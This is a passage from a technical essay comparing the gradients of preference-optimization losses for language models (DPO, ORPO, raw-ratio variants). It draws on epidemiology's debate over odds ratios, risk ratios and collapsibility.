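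AlphaPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues include in their tests, does amplify at low likelihoods. It scores a response by (β/α)(1 − p^(−α)), where p is the length-normalized likelihood, so the score's rate of change with log p is β·p^(−α). With α = 2, the best value in their pairwise runs, the factor p^(−α) is 4.9 at a likelihood of 0.45 and 1.2 at 0.9. AlphaPO therefore gives more weight to the less likely response, while ORPO gives more to the more likely one. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, AlphaPO and ORPO scored 29.5% and 29.7% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 31.6% and 32.8% on the 14-billion one. Whatever ORPO's factor 1/(1−P) contributes, giving more weight to the less likely response instead did not lower the scores much in these tests.

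Hong and colleagues' second argument holds up better. They drew 50,000 pairs of likelihoods uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratio spreads more widely than the log-ratio. They reason that a log-ratio loss needs a more extreme gap between the responses to reach the same value, so it suppresses rejected responses more. The pushes support this for likelihoods in the middle range. The weight σ(−C) falls to 0.1 when the contrast C reaches log 9. If the chosen response stays at 0.6, the rejected response must drop to 0.067 to reach that contrast under the log-ratio, but only to 0.14 under the log odds ratio. If the chosen response has risen to 0.9, the figures are 0.1 under the log-ratio and 0.5 under the log odds ratio.

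So the odds contrast often pushes harder at first and weakens sooner. This fits the paper's ablation, in which the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio did so only after overfitting began. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, but that doesn't make the two contrasts equally strong. Results from uniform draws also don't apply to whole-response probabilities, where the two contrasts coincide.

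### Is the log-ratio unfair to rejected responses?

Several papers hold that DPO pushes much harder on the rejected response, although the derivation above gives equal pushes. The results differ because the derivatives are with respect to different quantities. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which makes the derivative for the rejected response p_w/p_l times as large as the one for the preferred response. They call this gradient imbalance and identify it as the root cause of DPO's limitations.

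*SGDPO* (2025) derives the same relation for the probabilities divided by their reference values. In the earlier example, training moves a pair from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.15 and 0.3, so the chosen response is at 1.5 times its reference value and the rejected one at 0.75 times. With β = 1, the derivatives with respect to these ratios have magnitudes 0.22 and 0.44, so the second is twice the first. Multiplying each derivative by its own ratio gives 1/3, the push on each log-likelihood. *InfoPO* (2025) argues similarly that the gradient of each probability carries a factor 1/p, which becomes excessive as the rejected response becomes unlikely.

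The factor 1/p, however, drops out of the gradient with respect to the parameters. Training changes p only through the parameters, and the derivative of p with respect to them contains a factor p, which cancels 1/p. Ma and colleagues prove this in their first theorem, which assumes that each response has its own raw score and that the scores respond to the parameters with similar strength and nearly independently. Under these assumptions, one DPO step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one by the same amount.

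It is also doubtful that a contrast should be balanced in their sense. The simplest balanced contrast is p_w − p_l, whose pushes are proportional to p_w and p_l. For 100-token responses with probabilities around 10⁻²², those pushes would be too small to train the model. The logarithm keeps the push from vanishing at low likelihoods. There is a real asymmetry between chosen and rejected responses, but it arises inside ∇log p, and finding it requires looking at individual tokens.

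### Three tokens in one softmax

A language model computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. (The log-odds function is also called the logit, but here the word just means a raw score.) Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and each response is a single token. The chosen token has probability 0.2, the rejected one 0.7, and a bystander, which appears in neither response, 0.1.

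A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Both responses share that sum, so it cancels in log p_w − log p_l, and the log-ratio contrast is the chosen logit minus the rejected one. Its derivative is +1 with respect to the chosen logit, −1 with respect to the rejected logit, and 0 with respect to every other logit.

A token's log-odds equal its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' logits, and this sum differs between the two responses. The chosen token's log-odds change by 1 with its own logit, by −0.7/0.8 with the rejected token's logit and by −0.1/0.8 with the bystander's. The rejected token's log-odds change by 1 with its own logit, by −0.2/0.3 with the chosen token's logit and by −0.1/0.3 with the bystander's. Subtracting the rejected token's values from the chosen token's gives the second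 row of the table. The lower rows include the outer weight, which is 0.78 for the log-ratio and 0.90 for odds.

| | Chosen (0.2) | Rejected (0.7) | Bystander (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio contrast | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Odds contrast | +1.67 | −1.88 | +0.21 |
| Log-ratio loss, β = 1 | +0.78 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Odds loss, β = 1 | +1.51 | −1.69 | +0.19 |

The odds contrast raises the bystander because lowering a token's odds raises every other token, and the factor 1/(1−p) is larger for the rejected token. If the roles were swapped, so that the chosen token had 0.7 and the rejected one 0.2, all three signs would flip and the bystander would get −0.21.

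A bystander with an unchanged logit still gains probability when the softmax sum shrinks. In a small step under the log-ratio, the chosen token gets 86% of the probability that the rejected token loses, and the bystander gets 14%. Under odds, the shares are 82% and 18%. The zero in the table therefore refers to logits, and the difference between the contrasts is modest in terms of probabilities.

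In this setting, the chosen token can't lose probability. Under the log-ratio, its log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, which is always positive. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates likelihood displacement with three responses whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The second is preferred to the first in training, but both lose probability to the third, which never appears in the data. If the three responses had free logits in a single softmax, the preferred response's log-probability would have risen at a rate proportional to 1.1, so its fall in the illustration must come from something that a single softmax leaves out.

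### Why the cancellation fails over many tokens

For real responses, the model computes one softmax per token, and each softmax depends on the text before it. While the two responses share an opening, their tokens and contexts are identical, so their contributions to a whole-response log-ratio cancel completely. At the first token where they differ, the chosen and rejected tokens share one softmax, as in the example. After that, the contexts differ, so the two responses' tokens come from different softmaxes, whose sums no longer cancel.

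After the split, a step on the chosen response raises its token's logit in proportion to 1−p, where p is now the probability of that token, and lowers each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's probability. A step on the rejected response does the reverse. If the rejected token has probability 0.9 and two alternatives have 0.08 and 0.02, the log-ratio's gradient is −0.1 on the rejected token and +0.08 and +0.02 on the alternatives, before the outer weight. The log-ratio contrast therefore also raises the alternatives at every rejected token after the split.

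The factor 1−p creates the asymmetry discussed in the papers on gradient imbalance. A token that the model is sure of has a small gradient, and an unlikely token has a large one. Im and colleagues point out that dividing the gradient of a token's probability by that probability can let low-likelihood tokens dominate an update. This dominance is limited at the logits, where the gradient on a token's own logit cannot exceed 1. An almost impossible token has a gradient of about 1 and a token at 0.99 has a gradient of 0.01, so the first counts about a hundred times as much as the second. Reading 1/p literally would wrongly suggest a factor of about ten million for a token at 10⁻⁷.

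Their measurements fit that picture, with a few tokens accounting for much of the drop in a response's likelihood. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities were within 2.5 of the reference model's. But the largest single-token drop in a response was typically around 10, which divides that token's probability by about 22,000.

This factor also explains how the odds contrast affects long responses. Suppose every token in a response has the same probability p, so the length-normalized likelihood is also p. The odds contrast's factor of 1/(1−p) then exactly cancels each token's factor of 1−p. The table gives the loss's gradient on the logits of the responses' own tokens, summed over each response after the split, with β = 1 and length normalization for both contrasts.

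| p_w, p_l per token | Log-ratio: chosen, rejected | Odds: chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.45 | +0.03, −0.18 | +0.08, −0.08 |
| 0.45, 0.9 | +0.37, −0.07 | +0.92, −0.92 |

The log-ratio pushes equally on the two log-likelihoods and unequally on the logits, while the odds contrast does the reverse. In the second row, where the model is confidently wrong, the log-ratio barely lowers the logits of the rejected response's tokens, because each token is nearly certain. The odds contrast lowers them at almost full strength. This is the strongest theoretical reason to prefer odds when a developer needs to remove a habit that the model produces with near certainty.

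It also shows that a push of 9.17, or even 999, does not make the gradient explode, because the push multiplies a log-likelihood gradient that shrinks as fast as the push grows. When token probabilities vary, the total on a response's own tokens is smaller still, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one. For two tokens at 0.99 and 0.37, the total is 0.81·δ, and the 0.37 token gets 98% of it. The danger near certainty is a numerical error when p rounds to 1.

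The chosen and rejected responses have identical gradients over their shared opening, but the odds contrast pushes them unequally, so they don't cancel. For responses of equal length, with likelihoods of 0.45 for the chosen and 0.9 for the rejected, the net push is 1.67 − 9.17 = −7.5 per unit of gradient. The preference term therefore lowers the likelihood of the opening, even though it is part of the chosen response. Adding ORPO's fine-tuning term makes the net push +0.25 at λ = 0.1 and −0.88 at λ = 0.25. A length-normalized log-ratio also leaves a remainder if the responses differ in length, since each shared token then makes up a different fraction of each response.

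### When pushing up does not raise the chosen response

All these softmaxes share one set of parameters, so a step that lowers the rejected response also moves the chosen one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out the effect of a single DPO step with learning rate η. To first order, the probability of the chosen response changes by

η·β·σ(−βC)·p_w · ( ‖∇log p_w‖² − ∇log p_w · ∇log p_l ).

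The step on the chosen response contributes the squared length of that response's gradient, and the step on the rejected response subtracts the inner product of the two gradients. This product is large when the responses are similar, so that the same parameter changes raise both, and when the rejected response has the longer gradient. If the rejected gradient is three times as long as the chosen one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 1.5 in units of the chosen gradient's squared length, and the chosen response loses probability even though the loss pushes it up. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement and trace the problem to losses that specify only the difference between the two responses.

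InfoPO attributes falling chosen likelihoods to tokens that the two responses share. But shared tokens in an identical opening cancel under the log-ratio, so only those after the responses diverge, such as the same phrase in two different sentences, link the two responses' gradients. *P²-DPO* applies this to models that process images as well as text, concluding that a preference pair trains a part of the network only to the extent that the two responses' gradients on that part differ.

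The odds contrast changes when a small training step lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. This depends on the overlap, which is the dot product of the chosen and rejected responses' log-likelihood gradients, divided by the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. Under the log-ratio, the chosen response's likelihood falls when the overlap exceeds 1. Under odds, the threshold is (1−p_l)/(1−p_w), where p_w and p_l are the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. If p_w is 0.9 and p_l is 0.45, the threshold is 5.5, so a chosen response that the model already favors is well protected. If the two likelihoods are swapped, the threshold is 0.18, and a fairly weak overlap is enough to lower the chosen response's likelihood.

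ORPO's fine-tuning term raises the threshold again. For the typical pair at 0.6 and 0.5, the threshold is about 14 with λ = 0.1 and 2.5 with λ = 1. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with λ = 1, the chosen responses lost likelihood along with the rejected ones. With λ = 0.1, the chosen responses gained likelihood. These directions agree with the calculation, although nobody measured the overlap in those runs.

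### Raw ratios and how to bound them

With the log-ratio and odds contrasts, the gradient at each token's logits is at most β times a small constant. Contrasts that use a ratio without its logarithm have no such bound. The chi-squared contrast, p_w/q_w − p_l/q_l, changes with log p at a rate of p/q, so its pushes on log p_w and log p_l are β·σ(−βC) multiplied by p_w/q_w and p_l/q_l, respectively. For the forward-KL contrast, q_l/p_l − q_w/p_w, the multipliers are the inverses, q_w/p_w and q_l/p_l. All four multipliers equal 1 at the start of training, so both losses initially push exactly as DPO does.

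The contrasts diverge quickly on whole responses. The table shows the effect of two changes to a 100-token response at β = 0.1. In the first, every token of the chosen response loses 10% of its probability. In the second, every token of the rejected response gains 10%. In both cases, the other response in the pair stays at its reference value.

| Push on the response that moved | Chosen, tokens down 10% | Rejected, tokens up 10% |
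|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 0.0000014 | 1,378 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 3,765 | 0.0000038 |
| RDRO, α = 0.5 (no β) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each of the large numbers comes from dividing by a tiny value, q_l in the chi-squared contrast and p_w in the forward-KL contrast. The small numbers are just as much of a problem, because a response that has moved the wrong way gets almost no correction. χPO adds the logarithm to handle the small numbers, which turns the multiplier p/q into 1 + p/q, and uses clipping to handle the large ones.

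If the chosen response instead becomes much more likely under the chi-squared contrast, the multiplier grows, but σ(−βC) shrinks exponentially, which more than offsets this growth. With the rejected response near zero, the push on the chosen one never exceeds 0.28. Raw ratios are therefore dangerous mainly on pairs that the model is getting wrong.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the forward-KL score in their mathematics runs and had to lower β to 0.005 to get the best results. It averaged 26.7% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 28.4% on the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 30.2% and 32.8% for DPO and 22.2% and 24.0% for plain fine-tuning. The scores don't show whether large pushes caused the shortfall against DPO.

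A ratio in the formula is not a problem by itself. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) treats preference training as estimating a ratio R, which for DPO equals e^(−βC). The loss is R·h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R) for any convex function h, and the choice of h sets the size of the gradient. One choice gives the DPO loss, log(1+R), whose slope with respect to log R is R/(1+R), always below 1. Squared error, h(R) = (R−1)²/2, gives a slope of R² + 1/R. For a badly ranked pair with R = 10, the slope is 0.91 for DPO and about 100 for squared error. For a well ranked pair with R = 0.1, it is 0.09 for DPO and about 10 for squared error, so squared error still has a large gradient on a pair that needs no more training.

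In DDRO, the method that Takahashi and colleagues set out to repair, the push on a rejected response can spike. The loss term for that response is log(1 + 1/g), where g falls to zero as p/q rises to 1/α. With α = 0.5, the push is 1/g, which is 1 at the start, 19 when p/q reaches 1.9, and 199 at 1.99. It is infinite at 2, and the formula is undefined beyond that. A rejected response that resembles a chosen one can easily reach 2, since small gains on each token are enough. The log σ wrapper changes the push to 1/(1+2g), which never exceeds 1.

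RDRO needs no wrapper, because its target ratio cannot exceed 1/α. The bound follows from an assumption that the reference model's distribution is a mixture, which always contains α times the preferred distribution. The resulting pushes are

chosen: 1 − (1+α)·σ(t), rejected: (1−α)·σ(t), where t = log(p/q).

The upward push on the chosen response is at most 1. It falls to zero when p/q = 1/α and turns negative beyond that, down to −α. With α = 0.5, if each of a chosen response's 100 tokens has become 1% more likely, p/q is 2.7 and the loss already pushes the response down with a weight of 0.09. The push on a rejected response lies between 0 and 1−α.

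Gradient clipping, the usual remedy for spikes, rescales the gradient after it has been summed over a batch. Takahashi and colleagues point out that by then, one example with an enormous weight has determined the direction of the step, which rescaling doesn't change. RDRO instead limits each example's weight before the sum. Clipping is still useful because ∇log p can itself be large, and Takahashi and colleagues kept it on in their experiments.

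They compared RDRO with the wrapped version of DDRO on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the scores are corrected for length. On a dataset with only one labeled response per prompt, RDRO scored higher on all four models (17.3% against 15.7% on Llama 3 8B, for example), and the difference was statistically significant on the two Llama models. On a dataset with both a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt, RDRO and DDRO scored about the same, at 17.1% and 17.3% on Llama 3 8B. DPO, trained on the same data in pairs, scored 16.0% on that model but beat RDRO on Qwen 2.5 3B, 12.4% to 8.8%. Since DDRO already had bounded pushes in these runs, RDRO's gains are over one particular patch, and the results don't show how much worse an unpatched raw ratio would have done.

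## What epidemiology's dispute over odds ratios and risk ratios settled

Epidemiologists call the probability of an outcome its risk, so their name for the probability ratio is the risk ratio. They use it to compare the risk with and without a treatment, and the main alternative is the odds ratio. Cummings (2009), in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, describes more than twenty years of debate about which is better. He reports agreement that the two are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, and that the odds ratio suits most case-control studies. The dispute is about common outcomes, where the choice of ratio affects how large a treatment's effect looks and what researchers would predict for other patients.

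### Why case-control studies use odds

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), and then find out which of them had been exposed to a suspected cause. The method is efficient for rare diseases, but the researchers decide how many cases and controls to recruit, so their sample doesn't show how common the disease is.

*Authors' Reply* (Rosendaal and Reitsma, 2006) gives an example in which 20% of a population carry a trait, and the risk of disease is 2.5% for carriers and 1% for everyone else. Suppose the population is 100,000 and a study recruits all 1,300 cases and 1,300 random controls.

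| | Cases | Healthy people in the population | Controls in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 500 | 19,500 | 257 |
| Others | 800 | 79,200 | 1,043 |

In the study, 66% of carriers and 43% of non-carriers have the disease. The ratio of these shares is 1.5, below the true risk ratio of 2.5, and it would change if the study recruited more controls. The odds ratio is 2.54 in both the population and the study. The study recruits about one healthy person in 76, which divides the numbers of healthy carriers and healthy non-carriers by about 76. This factor cancels in the odds ratio, (500/800) ÷ (257/1,043).

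The statistician Jerome Cornfield described the odds ratio in 1951. According to *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis*, he didn't use that term, and he proposed the measure only because it approximates the risk ratio. Researchers often trust the approximation up to a risk of 10%. Cummings finds that at a baseline risk of 10%, the odds ratio is within 10% of the risk ratio when the risk ratio is between 0.1 and 1.8.

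For the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio, the outcome also has to be rare in every subgroup that contributes many cases. In Cummings' hypothetical data on car crashes, about 4% of people die, and seat belts halve the risk of death at both low and high speeds. The odds ratio is 0.49 before adjusting for speed and 0.36 after. Most deaths happen in high-speed crashes, where 25% of people with seat belts and 50% of those without die, so the approximation fails there.

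Some researchers look for a measure between the risk ratio and the odds ratio. *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (2025) proves that the effect measure from a complementary log-log model, log(1−p₁)/log(1−p₀), is always closer to the risk ratio than the odds ratio is. Here p₁ is the risk with the exposure and p₀ is the risk without it. If the risk is 90% with the exposure and 45% without it, the risk ratio is 2, this measure is 3.9 and the odds ratio is 11.

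### The case for odds

The odds ratio treats an outcome and its absence symmetrically. In another of Cummings' examples, 25 of 100 patients on a drug die, compared with 50 of 100 on a placebo. The odds ratio is 1/3 for death and 3 for survival, and each is the reciprocal of the other. The risk ratio is 0.5 for death and 1.5 for survival, and converting one into the other requires the baseline risk.

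The odds ratio can also take any positive value at any baseline risk, whereas the risk ratio has a ceiling. Since a risk cannot exceed 1, no treatment can more than double a baseline risk of 0.5. Inverting the ratio doesn't remove this constraint, though some defenders of the risk ratio propose it because a ratio below 1 has no such limit. A treatment still cannot double a baseline risk of 0.6. The ceiling is irrelevant for treatments that lower a risk, and their risk ratio can be the same at every baseline.

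The most contested argument is about portability. Few trials are large enough to measure the effect in every kind of patient, so doctors estimate a patient's baseline risk and apply the effect from a published trial. The table applies the effect from the trial above on four scales. The survival ratio is the risk ratio for *not* having the outcome.

| Scale | Effect in the trial (50% to 25%) | Predicted risk from a 10% baseline | Predicted risk from a 90% baseline |
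|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −25 points | −15% (impossible) | 65% |
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 5% | 45% |
| Odds ratio | 0.33 | 3.6% | 75% |
| Survival ratio | 1.5 | −35% (impossible) | 85% |

The trial fits all four scales equally well, so it cannot show which prediction is right for a patient at 90%.

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that the odds ratio is the portable measure and should replace the risk ratio in trials. Their derivation uses Bayes' rule and the shares of sick and healthy people who had an exposure. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer and 58% of people without it smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. When they hold these shares fixed and raise the prevalence of cancer from 10% to 90%, the odds ratio stays at 2.42 while the risk ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.11.

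They also collected 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials of a treatment) in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Across these trials, the odds ratio was not associated with how common the outcome was, but the risk ratio moved toward 1 as the outcome became more common.

The choice between the odds ratio and the risk ratio can affect treatment decisions. In a meta-analysis of hormone therapy for prostate cancer, the odds ratio for death from the cancer is 0.64 and the risk ratio is 0.75. At a baseline risk of 10%, doctors would need to treat 30 patients to prevent one death if they applied the odds ratio, and 40 if they applied the risk ratio. Doi and colleagues give 58 and 80 for this example, but those figures correspond to a baseline risk of 5%.

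### How readers misread odds ratios

Many readers mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. In one well-known case, a study of referrals for a heart procedure reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients, and for women compared with men. A newspaper wrote that Black people and women were 40% less likely to be referred. The risk ratio was 0.93, so they were actually 7% less likely to be referred.

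To measure how often trials create this risk, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, examined all 288 randomized trials that five leading medical journals published in 2008. Of the 193 with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 24 (12.4%) reported an odds ratio for it. In five of these, the logarithm of the odds ratio was more than twice that of the risk ratio. Another 41 of the 288 trials (14.2%) reported odds ratios for other outcomes or for subgroups, and in 19 of them at least one odds ratio diverged this much from the risk ratio. None of the 24 trial reports explicitly described the odds ratio as a risk ratio, but none warned readers about the difference.

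One of the trials compared two ways of helping very premature babies to breathe. In one subgroup, 89.0% of babies on the gentler method died or still needed breathing support at 28 days, compared with 94.3% on a ventilator. The odds ratio was 0.49 and the risk ratio 0.94, so a reader could mistake a 6% reduction for a 51% one. (Neither result was statistically significant.)

The odds ratio of 0.49 exaggerates the drop in bad outcomes but gives a fair idea of the relative rise in good ones. The share of babies who avoided the bad outcome was 11.0% with the gentler method and 5.7% with the ventilator, a ratio of 1.93. An odds ratio always equals the risk ratio for an outcome divided by the risk ratio for its absence, which here is 0.94/1.93. When almost everyone in both groups has the outcome, the first risk ratio is close to 1, so the odds ratio is close to the inverse of the second.

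### The exchange over portability

The *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* printed the replies to Doi and colleagues, and their response, in February 2022. The first reply, *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), raised noncollapsibility, the property that an odds ratio can be the same in every subgroup but different in the whole population. Its main objection was that Doi and colleagues had pooled trials of unrelated treatments, which can hide a trend within each treatment.

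They therefore calculated the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk within each of 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses that had at least three studies. Its magnitude was above 0.5 in nearly half of them. Most of the correlations were negative, meaning that studies with a lower baseline risk tended to have higher odds ratios.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. With three studies, a rank correlation exceeds 0.5 in magnitude a third of the time by chance, and with four studies, 42% of the time. The way researchers calculate the correlations might explain why most were negative, which chance in such small groups does not. The odds ratio includes the control group's risk, so when a control group has many events by chance, the measured baseline risk is higher and the odds ratio is lower. *Control prevalence trend bias*, by Bracken, Sinclair and colleagues,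 used simulations to identify two biases that always make treatments look more effective where the baseline risk is high.

Xiao and colleagues propose a model that reduces this problem by estimating the true risks in the treatment and control groups jointly, on the log-odds scale. Here the odds ratio is unrelated to the baseline only if the treated group's log-odds rise, on average, one for one with the control group's. Whether the odds ratio is portable must therefore be estimated from data rather than assumed. They applied the model to trials of sumatriptan, a headache drug, and found that the drug's odds ratio, risk ratio and risk difference all varied strongly with the baseline.

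In *The Odds Ratio is 'portable' across baseline risk*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2022) still defended the odds ratio. They called misreading it a trivial issue compared with the risk ratio's lack of portability. They also argued that noncollapsibility is not a bias, since any additional risk factor should be expected to produce it. For readers who want risks, they offered software that converts odds-ratio results into risk ratios or risk differences.

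The second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021), correlated both measures with baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses. Neither measure was consistently more stable, and in some meta-analyses the risk ratio was portable while the odds ratio wasn't. The paper also called the original derivation circular, because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that the odds ratio is constant.

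A calculation supports this charge. Suppose half the patients in a trial receive a drug that halves every patient's risk. If the baseline risk is 20%, treated patients make up 33% of those with the outcome and 53% of those without it. If the baseline risk is 80%, the figures are 33% and 75%, and the odds ratio falls from 0.44 to 0.17. Doi and colleagues' derivation requires both shares to stay fixed, so it assumes that the drug does not halve risk at both baselines. Doi and colleagues wrote that the shares need only be independent of prevalence, but the two sides dispute whether they are.

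A later study supports neither measure as a universal standard. *Variability of relative treatment effect among populations* (Murad, Wang and colleagues, 2024) grouped the trials in 27,692 Cochrane meta-analyses by the control group's risk. In at least 12% of the meta-analyses, the effect differed significantly between groups, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Most showed no significant difference, but many contained too few trials to detect one.

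### Choosing the scale by how a treatment works

Another way to choose a measure is to consider what the treatment does inside the body. In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps recommended the risk ratio for treatments that reduce a risk and the survival ratio for those that increase it. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) derives her rule from a causal model, using penicillin as an example.

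Penicillin can trigger anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in susceptible people. Suppose 10% of people are susceptible, and susceptibility is unrelated to the other causes of the reaction. Of those who would have escaped the reaction without penicillin, 90% still do, so the survival ratio is 0.9 at any baseline risk. Penicillin also prevents rheumatic fever after a throat infection. If it protects 40% of those who would have developed the fever, the risk ratio is 0.6 at any baseline risk. The table applies these illustrative figures at two baselines.

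| | Triggers, baseline 1% | Triggers, baseline 50% | Prevents, baseline 1% | Prevents, baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with the drug | 10.9% | 55% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Risk ratio | 10.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Odds ratio | 12.1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Survival ratio | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.004 | 1.4 |

Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on strong assumptions. The drug must not have the opposite effect in anyone, and susceptibility must be independent of the baseline causes and equally common in the populations being compared. None of the four kinds of mechanism they list makes the odds ratio constant. But the odds ratio is the same at every baseline if an outcome occurs when a hidden score passes a threshold, a treatment adds a fixed amount to that score, and the rest of the score follows a logistic distribution.

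In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) reach a similar rule using a model based on Russian roulette. One round kills one player in six regardless of health, so it multiplies everyone's probability of survival by 5/6, but its effect on the risk of death depends on how likely the person was to die anyway. They prove more generally that for any measure, there is a model of the outcome in which that measure separates the treatment's effect from the baseline.

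In their medical example, drugs for high blood pressure have a risk ratio for stroke of 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline risk of 20%, as Sheps' rule would predict. But the odds ratios are also close, at 0.60 and 0.55, and two groups are too few to tell a constant risk ratio from a nearly constant odds ratio.

Recent work still uses both arguments. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites Doi and colleagues' case for keeping the odds ratio when pooling studies with very different baselines. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) simulates comparisons between two drugs tested in separate trials against a common alternative. If patient characteristics change both drugs' effects equally on the log-risk scale, the risk ratio between them carries over to a new population. If they do so on the log-odds scale,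 the odds ratio carries over for patients with given characteristics but not for the population as a whole. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) reports growing interest in the risk difference, prompted partly by US Food and Drug Administration guidance that distinguishes effects in a whole population from effects in patients with given characteristics.

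### What carries over to training

A scale is portable only under an assumption about how the effect arises, and the structure of language models suggests one that favors odds. Adding a fixed amount to only one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by the same factor at every baseline. In the ideal model from DPO's derivation, p = q·e^(r/β)/Z, the same can hold for whole behaviors. If the reward for every refusal exceeds the reward for every other response by the same amount, the odds of refusing rise by the same factor on every prompt. A factor of 9 would raise a refusal rate from 1% to 8.3%, a risk ratio of 8.3, or from 50% to 90%, a risk ratio of 1.8.

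Actual training can depart from this ideal because rewards differ between refusals, prompts share parameters, and developers stop before the model reaches the optimum. A gradient step also changes a token's logit by an amount that depends on the token's current probability. A constant odds ratio is therefore only a reasonable first guess about a trained model, and developers can test it by measuring a behavior on prompts with different baselines.

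The case-control argument carries over too, as a reason to use the odds that a judge prefers one response, which DPO and ORPO both do. A preference dataset pairs each chosen response with one rejected response, however common good responses are, much as a matched case-control study pairs each case with one control. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form as the standard regression for such studies. The argument does not support ORPO's use of the odds that the model writes a response, because developers compute p_w and p_l directly from the model, with no sampling distortion to remove.

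The symmetry argument matters less for pairs of responses than for behaviors. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses only reverses the sign of either contrast, so the log-ratio is already symmetric in that sense. Odds also treat an event and its absence symmetrically. This is useful for describing refusals and non-refusals, but less so for a single response, whose absence covers every other text the model could write.

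The clearest difference from medicine is that the choice of contrast in a preference loss changes how the model is trained, because the contrast determines the gradient. A drug has the same effect on patients whether a journal reports an odds ratio or a risk ratio. In a preference loss, the odds contrast pushes a near-certain rejected response down much harder than the log-ratio does. Evidence that odds ratios are stable across medical trials cannot show which update produces a better model. The danger of misreading odds ratios is not a reason to reject an odds loss either, because it concerns how people interpret results.

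Once training is over, developers can report its effect on behavior on any scale, as medical researchers can with a treatment. Cummings recommends giving the risk in each arm of a trial alongside the ratio, and the same advice applies to developers, who can give the rate of a behavior before and after training. Developers can also run the original and trained models on the same prompts, while doctors never see the same patient both treated and untreated. This lets developers measure the change at each baseline rate instead of assuming that an effect measured on one set of prompts will carry over to another.

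## Pooling effects across prompts, people and wordings

Developers usually test a trained model on many prompts and report one figure for all of them. If that figure is an odds ratio, it can be smaller than the odds ratio on every individual prompt. Critics of the odds ratio raised this property, called noncollapsibility, in the dispute over portability. It results from averaging, so a larger test set doesn't remove it. The same effect occurs in preference data, which pool the judgments of people who disagree.

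### When a pooled figure matches its parts

Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials*. A trial recruits 20 patients from each of two groups and treats half of each group. Without treatment, the outcome is common in group A and rare in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
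| Risk with treatment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Risk difference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Risk ratio | 1.8 | 5 | 2.33 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |

A measure is *collapsible* if its pooled value is always a weighted average of its subgroup values. It is *strictly collapsible* if, whenever all subgroups have the same value, the pooled value is also the same. Didelez and Stensrud note in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures* that people who discuss odds ratios often say "collapsible" when they mean "strictly collapsible".

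For the risk difference, the weights are the sizes of the groups. For the risk ratio, each group's weight is its share of the people who would have had the outcome without treatment. In the table, five of these six people are in group A, so the pooled risk ratio is (5 × 1.8 + 1 × 5)/6, or 2.33. No weights work for the odds ratio, because it is 9 in both groups, so every weighted average is 9, but the pooled odds ratio is not. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2017), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, derive the weights for the risk ratio and use a similar argument to rule out weights for the odds ratio.

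Some measures aren't collapsible but still have a pooled value that always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup values. Colnet and colleagues show that this is true of the number needed to treat (1 divided by the risk difference), whose pooled value isn't generally a weighted average of the subgroup values. The odds ratio's pooled value can fall outside the range of the subgroup values.

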